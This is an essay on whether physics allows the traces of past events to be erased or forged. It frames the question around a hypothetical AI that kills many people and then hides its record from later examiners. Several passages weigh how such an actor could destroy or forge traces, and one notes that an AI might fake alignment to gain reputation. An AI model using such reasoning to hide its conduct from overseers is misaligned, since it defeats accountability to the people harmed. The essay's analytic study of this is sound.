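# Physical limits on erasing or forging traces of past events

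## What it means to erase or forge the past

Past events leave physical traces. A walker leaves footprints in wet sand, a meteorite leaves a crater on the Moon, and a fire leaves ash, smoke and some warm air. Physicists study why such traces exist and how long they last, while historians and forensic scientists work out how to read them and tell genuine ones from fakes. A question common to all these fields is how far an agent with great skill and resources could remove the traces of what it did, or fabricate traces of things that never happened.

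Suppose, for example, that an AI system far more capable than any human kills a large number of people. Later it meets an equally powerful agent that wants to know how the AI treated those who could not resist it. Can the AI hide what it did, or pass off a false history as the true one? Below, "the actor" means the agent whose conduct is in question, and "the examiner" means whoever later tries to learn what the actor did.

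Some writers on AI hope that a very powerful agent would treat weaker ones decently for the sake of its reputation. An agent that expects to deal with its equals one day would lose by killing weaker ones if those equals refuse to cooperate with known killers. This incentive works only if the equals can read the agent's record. An agent that can erase its record can take what it wants from the weak and still present itself as harmless. Forgery weakens the incentive further, because an examiner who knows that good histories are easy to fabricate has little reason to reward a real one. To be deterred, though, the agent need only think, when it chooses, that discovery is likely enough to be worth avoiding.

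### Four tasks and three senses of "cannot"

"Hiding the past" can mean any of four tasks, some much harder than others. A killer, for example, might leave a line of footprints on a beach.

Destroying every trace would mean leaving the world exactly as it would have been if the killer had never come. Smoothing the sand isn't enough, because the smoothing also moves sand, and the killer has also shed hair, stirred the air and blocked sunlight that would have warmed the ground.

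Making traces unreadable requires much less than erasing them completely. If a killer drives a herd of cattle over the footprints he left on a beach, the exact arrangement of the sand grains may still depend on where the footprints were, but no examiner can reconstruct them.

The killer might instead leave the original prints in place and plant false traces beside them by crossing the beach again in somebody else's shoes. The examiner must then choose between two accounts, and the killer gains if the examiner picks the wrong one or gives up.

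Replacing the whole record is the most ambitious of the four. The killer must spoil or remove every true trace that an examiner might check and supply a false history that is consistent wherever the examiner looks.

An argument that one of these tasks is impossible may not rule out the others. Proving that no actor could ever gather up every displaced molecule rules out total destruction, but cattle can still obscure tracks by trampling them.

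The word "cannot" also needs care, because it can mean three things. An act may be impossible in principle, like outrunning a beam of light, which physics forbids whatever the actor's resources. It may be physically possible but need more resources than any agent could plausibly have, like putting every grain of sand back where it lay before the walk. Or the actor may be able to do it but decide that it isn't worth the effort, as might happen with finding and altering every photograph taken on that coast that week. Better technology can ease the limit on resources, and higher stakes can change what is worth the effort, but neither changes what is possible in principle. The same three senses apply to the examiner, who may be unable to read a surviving trace or may decide that reading it isn't worth the effort.

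### Traces and records

A trace is any present physical feature that depends on whether a past event happened. A thought experiment shows why the dependence is essential. *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time* (Mlodinow and Brun, 2013) describes a sealed vessel with two chambers and a narrow gap between them. A small rotor in the gap turns by one position whenever a particle goes through, so its setting gives the net number of crossings. A dial that never touches the particles could show the same number if somebody had calculated their motion in advance and set it to match. But if the particles had started out slightly differently, the rotor would still have counted correctly and the dial would have been wrong. So only the rotor carries a trace of the crossings, while the dial carries a trace of the person who set it.

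A record is a trace that an examiner can read. Mlodinow and Brun give the example of mica, a mineral in which fast particles from space or from nuclear fission leave thin tracks of damaged crystal. Nobody could read these tracks until someone thought of etching the mineral with acid, which makes them visible. Etched tracks show how many particles passed and in which directions, though in general not when. Most interactions leave faint correlations spread over enormous numbers of particles, which are much harder to read than an unetched track. Mlodinow and Brun, following the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle, say that such information is perhaps retrievable in principle but certainly not in practice.

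Quantum physics also distinguishes between whether a record exists and whether observers can read it. *Redundant Records of the Past* (Strasberg, 2026) starts from the observation that a record always involves two points in time. A dinosaur fossil, for example, is evidence that there were dinosaurs, and the faint microwave radiation that fills the sky reflects the state of the universe about 13.5 billion years ago. Different observers can agree about such events because the events leave redundant records. Redundancy is the number of separate parts of the surroundings that each carry enough information to reveal the same event. Strasberg points out that even if an event has left its mark in a million places, observers are still limited in what they can measure in any of them.

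*Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History* defines a record as a present fact that is correlated, with high probability, with another fact in the past or the future. The present positions of the Earth, Moon and Sun are therefore a record of the next eclipse. But records of the past vastly outnumber records of the future, and the explanation involves entropy.

### How a trace forms

Entropy is the amount of information missing about a system's exact state when only its large-scale properties are known. If you tell a friend only that fifty of the hundred coins on a table show heads, about 10²⁹ arrangements fit that description. Your friend would need the answers to roughly 96 yes-or-no questions to learn the exact arrangement, so the entropy is about 96 bits. If you said instead that all hundred show heads, only one arrangement would fit, and the entropy would be zero. The second law of thermodynamics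 states that the total entropy of an isolated system tends to rise, because there are far more high-entropy arrangements than low-entropy ones.

In *Memory and Entropy* (2022), the physicist Carlo Rovelli uses this to explain why the world is so full of traces. His model is a closed room in which heavy balls fly about, bouncing off the walls and each other, while pendulums hang almost motionless from the ceiling. Now and then a ball strikes a pendulum and sets it swinging, and friction slowly brings it back to rest. Anyone who sees most of the pendulums still and a few swinging widely will infer that balls hit those few recently, so a wide swing is a trace of a past collision.

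Rovelli extracts three conditions from the model and argues that together they are enough to produce traces.

- The two systems are separate. Balls and pendulums meet rarely, so they take much longer to share out their energy than the whole period under consideration.
- The past has left a difference between them, such as a difference in temperature. The balls have more energy on average than the pendulums. If both had the same, a collision would be as likely to slow a pendulum as to speed it up, and a swing would reveal nothing.
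- The system that holds the trace equalises slowly. A pendulum that stopped at once would keep no memory of the blow.

The Moon and the meteorites that hit it fit the pattern, as do a beach and the people who walk on it. Rovelli expects the scheme to extend beyond differences in everyday temperature to differences in pressure and chemical composition. Photographic film needs a small addition to the scheme, because a single photon brings hardly any energy. The grains in the film are already in an unstable state, and the photon triggers a change in them.

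Forming a trace raises entropy. If a collision passes a small energy ΔE from the hotter system, at temperature Tₑ, to the one that holds the memory, at temperature Tₘ, the entropy eventually rises by about

ΔS ≈ ΔE/Tₘ − ΔE/Tₑ.

Rovelli argues that the information in a trace has to come from somewhere, and that this increase is its only possible source. For a hotter system so large that it hardly cools, he arrives at an upper limit on the information I that the memory can hold at any one time:

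I < [Cₘ(Tₑ − Tₘ)² / (k Tₑ Tₘ)] × (1 − e^(−τₘ/τₑₘ)).

Here Cₘ is the heat capacity of the memory system, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The time τₘ is how long the memory system takes to settle by itself, and τₑₘ is how long the two systems take to reach a common temperature. Dividing the result by 0.69 converts it to bits. The limit is zero if there is no temperature difference or if traces fade instantly.

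A falling stone illustrates the mechanism. A one-kilogram stone that drops ten metres from a cliff onto soil arrives with about 98 joules of energy, more than 10²² times the typical thermal energy of a molecule in the ground. Rovelli treats the energy of such a stone, divided by k, as an "effective temperature", which here is about 7 × 10²⁴ degrees. The stone and the soil therefore differ enormously in temperature, and the cliff kept them apart until the fall. On impact, the orderly downward motion of the stone's molecules becomes disorderly motion in the soil. Spread through ten kilograms of earth, the energy warms it by about a hundredth of a degree, and the entropy rises by some 3.5 × 10²² bits.

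The stone's fall leaves a dent and some warmth in the ground. The dent fades slowly and may last until rain and earthworms level it. The warmth spreads out within hours and merges with the daily swings in ground temperature. The information an examiner can get from the dent, such as where the stone fell and roughly how hard, is a minute fraction of what Rovelli's limit would allow.

### Reversible laws, irreversible events

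The basic laws of motion do not distinguish past from future. A film of two billiard balls colliding, played backwards, shows another collision that obeys the same laws. Yet large-scale events do not run backwards in practice. As Mlodinow and Brun remark, smoke never gathers and returns to its chimney, and a dropped egg never jumps back into its shell. In a reversed film of the stone's fall, countless randomly jostling molecules in the soil happen to push upwards at the same instant, cooling the ground slightly and throwing the stone to the top of the cliff. The laws of motion allow this, but the University of Illinois Physics Van's *Converting Between Kinetic and Thermal Energy* compares the odds, in the similar case of a water balloon, to rolling a one billions of times in a row, and the odds for the stone are far lower.

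A trace never strictly proves the event behind it. Rovelli (2022), in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, imagines a pond with rings of waves spreading from one spot, and asks what must have happened earlier if no stone fell in. According to mechanics, some extremely well-coordinated earlier motion of the water would have produced exactly these rings. We dismiss this possibility because water left alone settles down. The inference from the rings to the stone is statistical and depends on an assumption about what the world was like before.

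### The low-entropy past

Footprints illustrate that assumption. Wolpert and Kipper (2024), in *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, discuss a line of prints on an otherwise smooth beach. The prints are evidence of a walk only because the beach was smooth beforehand, a condition that philosophers call the "ready state". We can infer that it was smooth without having seen it, because the last high tide would have levelled almost any pattern short of something like a hole tens of metres deep. The prints must therefore have appeared since that tide. The levelling is irreversible, because it turns many different patterns into the same smooth surface while the combined entropy of waves and sand increases. It also erases any earlier footprints.

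Low entropy here refers to the pattern on the surface, and the grains underneath can be close to equilibrium the whole time. The ready state doesn't have to be tidy either. If fallen stones on the floor of a cave spell "Help!", the message stands out because stones that fall from a roof normally lie scattered at random. Both inferences assume that nobody has tampered with the scene. Rovelli (2020) states this assumption explicitly in *Memory and entropy*, an earlier draft of his paper on traces. A capable actor with something to hide would try to violate it.

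We know that the tide reset the beach from other traces, which had ready states of their own, and so on backwards. The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer end this regress by assuming that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, which serves as the ready state behind all the others. Wolpert and Kipper are sympathetic but find a gap. Albert and Loewer explain records through systems whose own entropy is rising, like a melting block of ice, whereas the Earth, which takes in sunlight and gives off waste heat, has kept its entropy roughly level for a very long time. Wolpert and Kipper's account relies instead on the process that resets the beach and the rise in total entropy that this process causes.

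Without a low-entropy past, the reasoning that predicts higher entropy tomorrow also implies higher entropy yesterday. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) notes that our memories and records would then very probably be wrong. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* explains that a chance fluctuation is far more likely to produce fake records than the events they seem to record. For example, it is much more likely to produce a library about Napoleon than a Napoleonic war.

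Physicists disagree about what justifies the assumption that entropy was low in the distant past. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, compare it with the hypothesis that each of us is a brain that has just formed by chance, complete with false memories. They show that the two hypotheses have the same logical form, because each fixes the entropy of the universe at a single moment, the distant past in one case and the present in the other. Physics alone does not determine which moment to choose. They also find that the usual argument for the chance-formed brain is circular. It relies on the known laws of physics, but we know those laws only through records of past experiments, which we would have to distrust if we accepted the argument. *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* (2018) argues instead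 that we can infer the low-entropy past. On this view, we should bet on whichever past would make the present typical, so a dinosaur bone is evidence of a dinosaur and history books about Napoleon are evidence of a French emperor.

This dispute is of little use to an actor trying to hide its past. An examiner who stopped assuming a low-entropy past would have no reason to believe the records of the actor's crimes, but also no reason to believe any other record, including the evidence for the physics that prompted the doubt. Any examiner the actor has reason to deceive will therefore accept the assumption. The more important disagreement is over what an actor can do to its own traces when traces are generally reliable. There are three main views. The first is that an actor cannot hide a history of conduct, because the traces spread too widely and too fast for any actor to collect them. The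 second is that most of the past is lost anyway, because traces fade and mix until no examiner could read them, whether or not anyone wanted them gone. The third is that a false record can replace the true one, so that the examiner finds plenty of evidence and draws the wrong conclusion from it.

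## The view that a history of conduct cannot be hidden

The futurist Adam Ford defends this view in two essays, *Transparency of History in Galactic Game Theory* and *Cosmic Auditability as Alignment Pressure*. He argues that no civilisation can recall the signals it has emitted, and that mature civilisations will be able to reconstruct one another's histories. An AI that mistreated humans would therefore leave a permanent record of it, and concern for its reputation would give it a reason to behave well.

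The argument needs several premises besides these two, and they are of different kinds.

| Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Conduct on Earth leaves traces far from Earth | Physics |
| The actor cannot recover or spoil all of those traces | Physics |
| The surviving traces are detailed enough to distinguish good treatment from bad | Physics, but nobody knows how much detail survives |
| Other civilisations exist, and the actor will one day deal with them | A guess about other civilisations |
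| They will be able and willing to investigate | A guess about other civilisations |
| They will treat an AI worse if its record is bad | A guess about other civilisations |
| The AI expects all this and gives it weight | A guess about the AI |

Suppose an AI gives even odds to each of the three guesses about other civilisations and treats them as independent. It would put the chance of facing judgement at one in eight, even if it were sure of the physics. That chance might still deter it from mistreating humans if the penalty were severe and treating them decently required little sacrifice.

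*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, an online essay, proposes making one of these guesses more likely to come true by asking the other civilisations directly. People would use existing transmitters, such as those of the Deep Space Network, to warn distant listeners that Earth may soon produce a dangerous AI. They would also ask the listeners to treat an AI better if it treated its creators well, and promise to do the same for any AI the listeners create.

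The proposal could influence an AI even if nobody ever replied. The AI would learn of the message from its training data and could not be sure who had heard it. The essay suggests aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, partly because the AI would have to wait about five million years before it could infer anything from the lack of a reply. The AI also could not get there first, since a ship travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after the message.

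Readers of the essay objected that nobody had shown a transmitter on Earth could send a readable signal to Andromeda, or that strangers could decipher a language designed for the purpose. They also thought a society advanced enough to pick up the message would probably have faced the same problem already. One supporter of the plan said that exposing the AI as a suspect would make it "double down" on pretending to be aligned, and counted this as an advantage. But it also points to a weakness, because a rule that rewards an AI for treating its creators well would equally reward a convincing pretence. The essay tells listeners to wait until they have "somehow verified" who controls Earth, but does not say how they could do this. The plan therefore depends on Ford's claim that outsiders can reconstruct what happened.

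### Lewis and the perfect cover-up

The best philosophical support for that claim comes from Lewis's (1979) *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, which is not about AI. Lewis tried to explain what makes statements of the form "if this had happened, that would have followed" true. His example was President Nixon pressing a button that launches nuclear missiles. On Lewis's theory, "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" is true if, among the imaginary worlds where Nixon presses it, war breaks out in the one most like ours.

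The philosopher Kit Fine objected that this gives the wrong answer, because a world in which Nixon presses the button and the signal fails in the wire seems much more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied by asking what it would take for the world with the failed signal to become exactly like ours again.

Lewis assumed, for the sake of argument, that the laws of nature are deterministic. The complete state of the world at one moment then fixes its state at every other moment, so two histories that obey the same laws either match at all times or never match exactly. For our history to lead to Nixon pressing the button, Lewis needed a small local breach of our laws, which he called a miracle. A second small miracle could stop the signal on its way to the rockets.

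Plenty of evidence that Nixon pressed the button would remain. His fingerprint is on it, he is still trembling, and there is less gin in his bottle. A tape has recorded the click, the wire is slightly warmer, and light carrying an image of his finger has gone out of the window into space. Removing all this would take many more miracles of different kinds, because making a pulse of current vanish is a different process from rearranging the magnetised grains on a tape. Lewis concluded that one small miracle is enough to make two histories diverge, but that only a huge and varied one could make them converge again.

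By Lewis's argument, destroying every trace of a crime is impossible in principle, at least if the laws of nature are deterministic, because the actor would have to break them. But the argument doesn't show that a readable record would survive. Lewis accepted that most traces are so small, scattered or complicated that no human detective could ever read them, and his argument only required that they exist.

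Lewis traced the difference to what he called the asymmetry of overdetermination. He defined a *determinant* of a fact as a minimal set of conditions at another time that, given the laws of nature, guarantees the fact. An event seldom has more than one or two determinants at any earlier time. A death has two, for example, in the rare case where two bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment. Lewis argued that an event has an enormous number of determinants at any later time, because many separate combinations of its traces would each guarantee that it happened.

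He borrowed an example from the philosopher Karl Popper. When a wave spreads outwards from a point, an observer could work out what happened at the centre from any one of countless small samples of the wave. Nobody sees the reverse, a wave that shrinks inwards from a great distance and vanishes at a point.

Lewis also allowed that somebody might have faked a particular trace. But other traces may show that nobody had the means to fake it, and together with the suspect trace they could still be enough to establish the event. He did not present any of this as a necessary truth. He thought the asymmetry might hold only in our part of space and time, and he admitted that he did not know how to connect it with entropy.

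### Cleland and the decisive trace

Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, used Lewis's idea to defend geology, palaeontology and other historical sciences. Henry Gee, an editor of *Nature*, had dismissed hypotheses about the remote past as unscientific because nobody can test them by experiment. Cleland replied that historical scientists, though they cannot rerun the past, have the advantage of many independent chances to find out what happened.

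She compares their position with a detective's. Someone who wants to commit the perfect crime must deal with footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin, disturbed dust, and light already travelling into space. Each trace must be erased separately, because wiping away a fingerprint leaves the footprints, and removing one footprint leaves the others. A single oversight may be enough to convict. It would have been far easier to prevent the crime, because the criminal only had to refrain from firing the gun.

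According to Cleland, historical scientists propose several rival explanations for a puzzling set of traces and then look for a "smoking gun". By this she means a trace, or a small group of traces, that shows one of the rivals to be clearly the best explanation of everything found so far. Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Before 1980 the proposed causes included disease, climate change, volcanic eruptions and an asteroid impact, and no available evidence clearly favoured any of them.

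A thin layer of clay, found all over the world, marks the end of the Cretaceous period about 65 million years ago. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long the clay had taken to settle. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that falls to Earth in meteoritic dust at a known rate. They found about ten parts per billion, against a normal level of roughly 0.3. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust but more plentiful in asteroids and in the mantle, which supplies material to volcanoes. Only two of the rival explanations for the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous could therefore account for so much of it, an asteroid impact and volcanic eruptions.

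Quartz grains in the same layer had a pattern of fractures that geologists knew from only two settings, impact craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Because of this evidence, most geologists accepted the impact explanation over the alternative. Researchers later identified a crater of the right age, Chicxulub in Mexico. Few geologists would have changed their minds without it, because an impact in the deep ocean could have left a crater that the moving sea floor has since destroyed.

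Cleland argues that scientists would have had excellent grounds for inferring the impact even without the iridium. The clay also contains droplets of glass from molten rock, carbon molecules with gases from space trapped inside them, and tens of thousands of times the usual amount of soot and ash. This is close to what Lewis had in mind, since several separate collections of traces are each strong evidence on their own. The example shows how widely a huge event scatters its traces, but because nobody tried to remove them, it doesn't show how many would survive a deliberate effort to do so.

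Cleland's version of overdetermination is also weaker than Lewis's, because she allows that a set of traces may make an event highly probable without guaranteeing it.

### Elga's egg

Elga (2001), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, showed that the stronger version fails. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot frying pan at 8:00. By 8:05 the egg is cooked, Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour has videotaped it all. Lewis would expect these traces together to guarantee that she cracked an egg.

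To test this, Elga starts with the state of the world at 8:05 and runs the laws of motion backwards. If he uses the exact state, he gets the actual history in reverse. The egg gives its heat back to the pan. Vibrations in the metal and sound waves in the air converge on the egg, squeeze it into a ball and throw it up into the shell, which closes around it. The reversal works only if every molecule moves in exactly the right way.

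Next he shifts a few molecules in the pan slightly and runs the laws backwards again. The displaced molecules hit their neighbours slightly off course, and the disturbance soon spreads through the pan and into the air. The converging waves never form, so nothing throws the egg upwards, and it sits in the pan. Further back in time it cools, and further back still it is rotten.

Run forward in time, this altered history is bizarre. A puddle of rotten slime gathers in the pan long before breakfast, gradually becomes fresher and warmer, and by 8:05 looks exactly like a freshly fried egg. Gretta's memory and the neighbour's tape form by equally strange coincidences. The laws of motion permit every step. So at 8:05 two worlds can contain the same egg, memory and tape, and differ only in the positions of a few molecules, even though Gretta cracked an egg in only one of them.

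The odd history is in one sense the typical one, and the stone that fell from a cliff in the earlier example gives a figure for this. Its fall raised the entropy by about 3.5 × 10²² bits. Running the laws forwards never turns two different states into the same one, so the states that a real fall could have produced make up at most

2^(−3.5 × 10²²)

of all the states that look the same on a large scale. Anyone who picked one of those states at random and worked backwards would almost certainly find no fall.

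Elga's result gives an actor no new way to hide past conduct. Elga compares two complete histories, and nobody can move from one to the other, so moving molecules in the pan at 8:05 would not undo what Gretta did at 8:00. An examiner who assumes a low-entropy past can dismiss the history with the slime.

*Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences (2011)* offers a similar defense of Lewis. It proposes that we should compare worlds by the laws of sciences such as thermodynamics as well as by the fundamental laws. A world full of eggs that un-rot would then count as very unlike ours. This may rescue Lewis's theory of "if" statements, but the traces establish nothing without the second law.

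Elga's result weakens the claim that history is impossible to hide. Lewis had said it was plausible that many combinations of traces could lawfully arise only from the event itself. Elga shows that they could arise in other ways, so traces can at most make one history much more probable than its rivals. Assuming a low-entropy past rules out rivals that depend on astronomically unlikely coincidences, but it does not rule out forgery, which is consistent with the second law.

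### Turner and the colours of dinosaurs

The philosopher Derek Turner raised a different objection in 2005 and 2007. He granted that events leave many traces, but argued that natural processes destroy so much information that the asymmetry of overdetermination tells historians little about what they can hope to learn. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the simple example of a ball released from the rim of a bowl. The ball comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, so nobody can tell from its final position where it was released. Lewis could reply that the ball has warmed the bowl and stirred the air along its path, so some trace of the starting point remains, but Turner is concerned with what an investigator could actually read.

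Turner reasonably chose the colours of dinosaurs as an example of a question that scientists would probably never answer. But in 2008, Jakob Vinther and colleagues reported that fossil feathers can preserve melanosomes, the microscopic bodies that hold pigment. In living birds, the shape of melanosomes is related to the colour of the feather. In 2010 another team used the same approach on the small feathered dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* and concluded that the dark stripes on its tail had been chestnut to reddish-brown.

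Cleland (2011), in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, uses the fossil feathers in her reply. She distinguishes processes that *destroy* information from those that only *degrade* it, and suspects that Turner and Sober mistook much degradation for destruction. The Chicxulub crater, for example, lies under a kilometre of younger rock and is invisible from the surface, but airborne instruments detected it as a circular disturbance in the Earth's gravity at least 170 kilometres across. Cleland concludes that scientists can never rule out finding a smoking gun for any hypothesis about the past, though she accepts that traces fade with time and may eventually disappear.

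Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, admits that he lost his bet "in dramatic fashion" but argues that one success, however striking, does not show that most lost information is recoverable. Success also tends to raise finer questions. Palaeontologists who know the colour of an adult's feathers can now ask about the colour of its hatchlings, or of its eyes, which depends on parts that seldom fossilise. Even the new method leaves room for dispute. One team inferred from melanosomes that the early bird-like animal *Archaeopteryx* had black wing feathers, but another team used X-rays to map chemical remains across a whole feather and found it lighter with black edges. Turner now thinks that how much of the past survives is a scientific question, which philosophers cannot settle by general argument in either direction.

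Turner seems right about that, and his examples suggest that an actor could most easily conceal small facts. Palaeontologists know that an asteroid struck and that the tyrannosaurs died out, but they will probably never know exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive on the day of the impact. If humanity vanished, its disappearance would be a large fact, like the asteroid strike. An examiner judging the AI's conduct might need much smaller facts to tell whether it had killed everyone or had tried and failed to save them from a plague.

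However, Turner also distinguishes between betting that scientists will not answer a question with present methods and betting that they will not answer it with any future method. The first bet would have been safe for dinosaur colours, but he made the second and lost. An actor that expects to meet more advanced examiners must make the second kind of bet about every trace it leaves behind. Turner thinks some of these bets are safe, such as the bet that nobody will ever find out whether it rained on a particular spot 3,000 years ago. But the actor has to choose which traces to ignore before it knows what its examiners will be able to read.

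### Why one trace might be enough

Despite these objections, the actor must still deal with every trace that an examiner might read, while the examiner may need only one. Suppose an event leaves *n* such traces and the actor finds and destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that none is left is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 99.9 per cent, the actor has a 37 per cent chance of removing all the traces when there are 1,000, and about a one in 22,000 chance when there are 10,000.

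The examiner can fail too. If the examiner notices each surviving trace with probability *q*, the chance that the actor escapes is

(1 − (1 − *p*)*q*)ⁿ.

If the examiner notices only one surviving trace in a thousand, the same actor with 10,000 traces escapes 99 per cent of the time. Its chance of escaping would fall back to one in 22,000 only if there were about ten million traces. The imbalance therefore favours the examiner only if there are very many traces or the examiner is good at finding them.

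The formula also assumes that each trace survives or is destroyed independently of the others, as in Cleland's account of the perfect crime. But a fire can destroy the fingerprints, hair and papers in a house together. An actor able to melt a city could destroy billions of traces without finding any of them individually. The melted ground would show that something terrible had happened there, though perhaps not what or why. Melting the city also wouldn't erase the light that had already left it.

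Above all, the argument assumes that the examiner can recognise a true trace. Cleland herself says scientists can see the importance of a smoking gun only if they already have the right hypothesis in mind, and that they may never think of it. Scientists had known of fossil feathers since 1861, but nobody searched them for pigment bodies until Vinther did. In The Scientist's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years*, he recalls that when he first presented the idea, everyone thought he was "going off on a whim". The Alvarezes found the iridium while trying to measure time.

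A trace can also be easy to see without establishing what caused it. Cleland discusses a 1.9-kilogram meteorite from Mars, found in Antarctica in 1984. It contains tiny crystals of magnetite, an iron mineral, and about a quarter of them have a shape and purity that scientists had otherwise seen only in crystals made by bacteria. In 1998 the team that studied the crystals called them a smoking gun for ancient life on Mars. Most other scientists were unconvinced, because an unknown non-biological process might make such crystals, and years of work on the rock had turned up no second trace that was equally hard to explain.

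In the asteroid case, by contrast, the quartz supported the evidence from the iridium. One trace is enough only when the examiner can rule out other explanations for it, which usually requires more traces. If an actor misses one true trace but plants a thousand that contradict it, the examiner may well find the true one and dismiss it as fake.

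## The view that most of the past is lost anyway

Cleland and Turner disagreed about how much of the past is lost for good. The physicist Charles Bennett thinks nearly all of it is, at least for anyone who stays on Earth. Bennett works at IBM and helped found quantum information science, the study of how information behaves in systems that obey quantum physics. IBM (2026) announced in March that he would share the 2025 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with his collaborator Gilles Brassard.

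In lectures from 2006 onwards, Bennett argued that most information about past events leaves the planet as heat radiation and that nobody on Earth can recover it. If he is right, much of the evidence that someone might want to hide will probably be lost without any effort on their part.

### Lost poems and washed-out mud

Bennett (2009), in *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past, and the Birth and Death*, uses the Greek poet Sappho to warn against the common assumption today that a fact is safe once it is public. Readers in antiquity had nine books of her poems, but her dialect died out, teachers dropped her work, and people threw away or reused the manuscripts. An earlier lecture, Bennett (2006), in *Quantum State Transformations, Nonlocality, etc*, quotes the classicist Martin West, who in 2005 counted only 21 fragments with even one complete stanza and four poems complete enough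 to appreciate as wholes. Scholars had just added the fourth, using text recovered from the papyrus casing of an Egyptian mummy.

Most facts are never written down. Bennett shows a 1965 photograph of a dried river bed in Las Vegas, with cracks in the mud and small craters left by raindrops. A few days later, more rain washed the pattern away. He asks whether any physical record of it would still exist if nobody had taken the photograph.

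Many scientists would say that the text of a burned book survives in principle. The exact state of the smoke, ash and heat still determines what was on its pages, even though nobody could ever read it. Bennett finds this answer appealing, partly because denying it seems to concede that the past is whatever people believe it to be. But he thinks such information does get lost from the Earth, though "not from the universe".

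### Four classes of information

Bennett began with three levels of privacy and added a fourth to make room for cases like the mud.

*Quantum* information exists only for a time, and afterwards it is best to think of it as never having existed. *Computation and Civilization* (Bennett 2013) illustrates this with an interferometer, a device in which a photon (a particle of light) can take two paths that meet at a half-silvered mirror with two exits. If an experimenter blocks either path, the photons that get through are equally likely to leave by either exit. If both paths are open and nothing records which one a photon takes, every photon leaves by the same exit. Bennett concludes that each photon followed a *superposition*, a quantum combination of both paths. He says that even God doesn't remember which path the photon took, because the question has no answer.

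*Classically private* information has left many copies in its surroundings, enough for observers to agree about it, but on Earth it now survives in only a few places. Bennett's example is the gold rings that Venetians dropped into their lagoon every year for several centuries to celebrate the city's marriage to the sea. The rings are still in the lagoon, but nobody knows where. A secret shared by three people is another example. Its owners can destroy the evidence and then lie with little fear of exposure.

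*Public and permanent* information exists in so many copies that nobody could feasibly erase them all. Anyone who lies about it only looks foolish.

*Classical but escaped* information was once visible to anyone, but every copy has since left the Earth in heat radiation. Bennett's examples include unrecorded raindrops and the arrangement of the rice grains in his lunch.

Bennett is unsure how to classify some cases. The American labour leader Jimmy Hoffa disappeared in 1975. Police presumed that the Mafia had murdered him but never found a body. The evidence may still be on Earth, in which case Hoffa's fate is classically private, or it may have escaped. Bennett has the same doubt about the lost writings of antiquity. Sappho's lost poems were public for centuries, so information can drop out of the "permanent" class when people stop copying it.

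### The calculation

Bennett supports the fourth class with an estimate of how much information the Earth radiates and how much it could store.

He takes each square metre of the Earth to radiate about 300 watts at a temperature of 300 K (27 °C). Dividing energy by temperature gives entropy, so each square metre sends out 1 joule per kelvin every second. One bit of entropy is *k* ln 2, or about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, which makes the outflow about 10²³ bits per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, and the total comes to

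1 / (9.6 × 10⁻²⁴) × 3.2 × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10³⁰ bits per square metre per year.

Bennett rounds this to 10³⁰. The result changes little with the wattage. He used 100 watts in 2006 and 200 watts in *A Quantum View of the Origin of Randomness, Classicality and Complexity* (2008), and got close to 10³⁰ both times.

Rock is the natural place to look for storage, because atoms locked into a crystal can stay put for geological ages. Bennett assumes a crust 10 kilometres thick that holds one bit per cubic nanometre, in details such as which atom sits where and which places in the crystal are empty. Under each square metre there are 10⁴ cubic metres of crust, and each cubic metre contains 10²⁷ cubic nanometres, so the column holds 10³¹ bits. If rock lasts about 10⁸ years before the Earth recycles it, the crust can take in new information at a rate of

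10³¹ / 10⁸ = 10²³ bits per square metre per year.

Bennett's slides give 10²², which looks like a mistake, since the factors printed beside it multiply to 10²³. The difference hardly affects the argument, because even with the higher figure, the Earth radiates about 30 million times as much as its rock could capture.

People add very little to this. In 2009 Bennett estimated that a billion heavy users of information each stored 100 gigabytes a year, or about 10²¹ bits for the whole world. Output has grown greatly since then. In *2025年我国年度数据生产量达52.26ZB*, the Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reports official figures that China produced 52.26 zettabytes (trillion gigabytes) of data in 2025, about 27 per cent of the world total. The world therefore produced about 190 zettabytes, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ bits.

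Most of that data soon disappears. China's total storage grew by 21 per cent to 2.53 zettabytes, so it added about 0.44 zettabytes during the year, less than 1 per cent of the data the country produced. If the rest of the world kept the same share, humanity stored roughly 1.3 × 10²² more bits, a little over ten times Bennett's estimate for 2009.

Spreading the human figures over the Earth's surface puts everything in the same units.

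| Flow of information | Bits per square metre per year |
|---|---|
| Heat radiated into space | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| The most that new rock could capture | 10²³ |
| All data that people produced in 2025 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Data that people added to storage in 2025 (rough estimate) | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Data that people stored in 2009 (Bennett's estimate) | 2 × 10⁶ |

These numbers are strong evidence that the Earth is very unlikely to keep a record of everything that happens on it, but much weaker evidence about any particular fact. Nearly all of the 3 × 10³⁰ bits describe the jostling of molecules, which no examiner will ever need to know. Recording that somebody killed a city's inhabitants on a certain day takes a few hundred bits. At the density Bennett assumes for rock, all the data that people produced in 2025 would fit into a litre and a half. Lack of space therefore poses little danger to an important fact.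 The greater danger is that nobody will record it in something durable before the evidence disappears.

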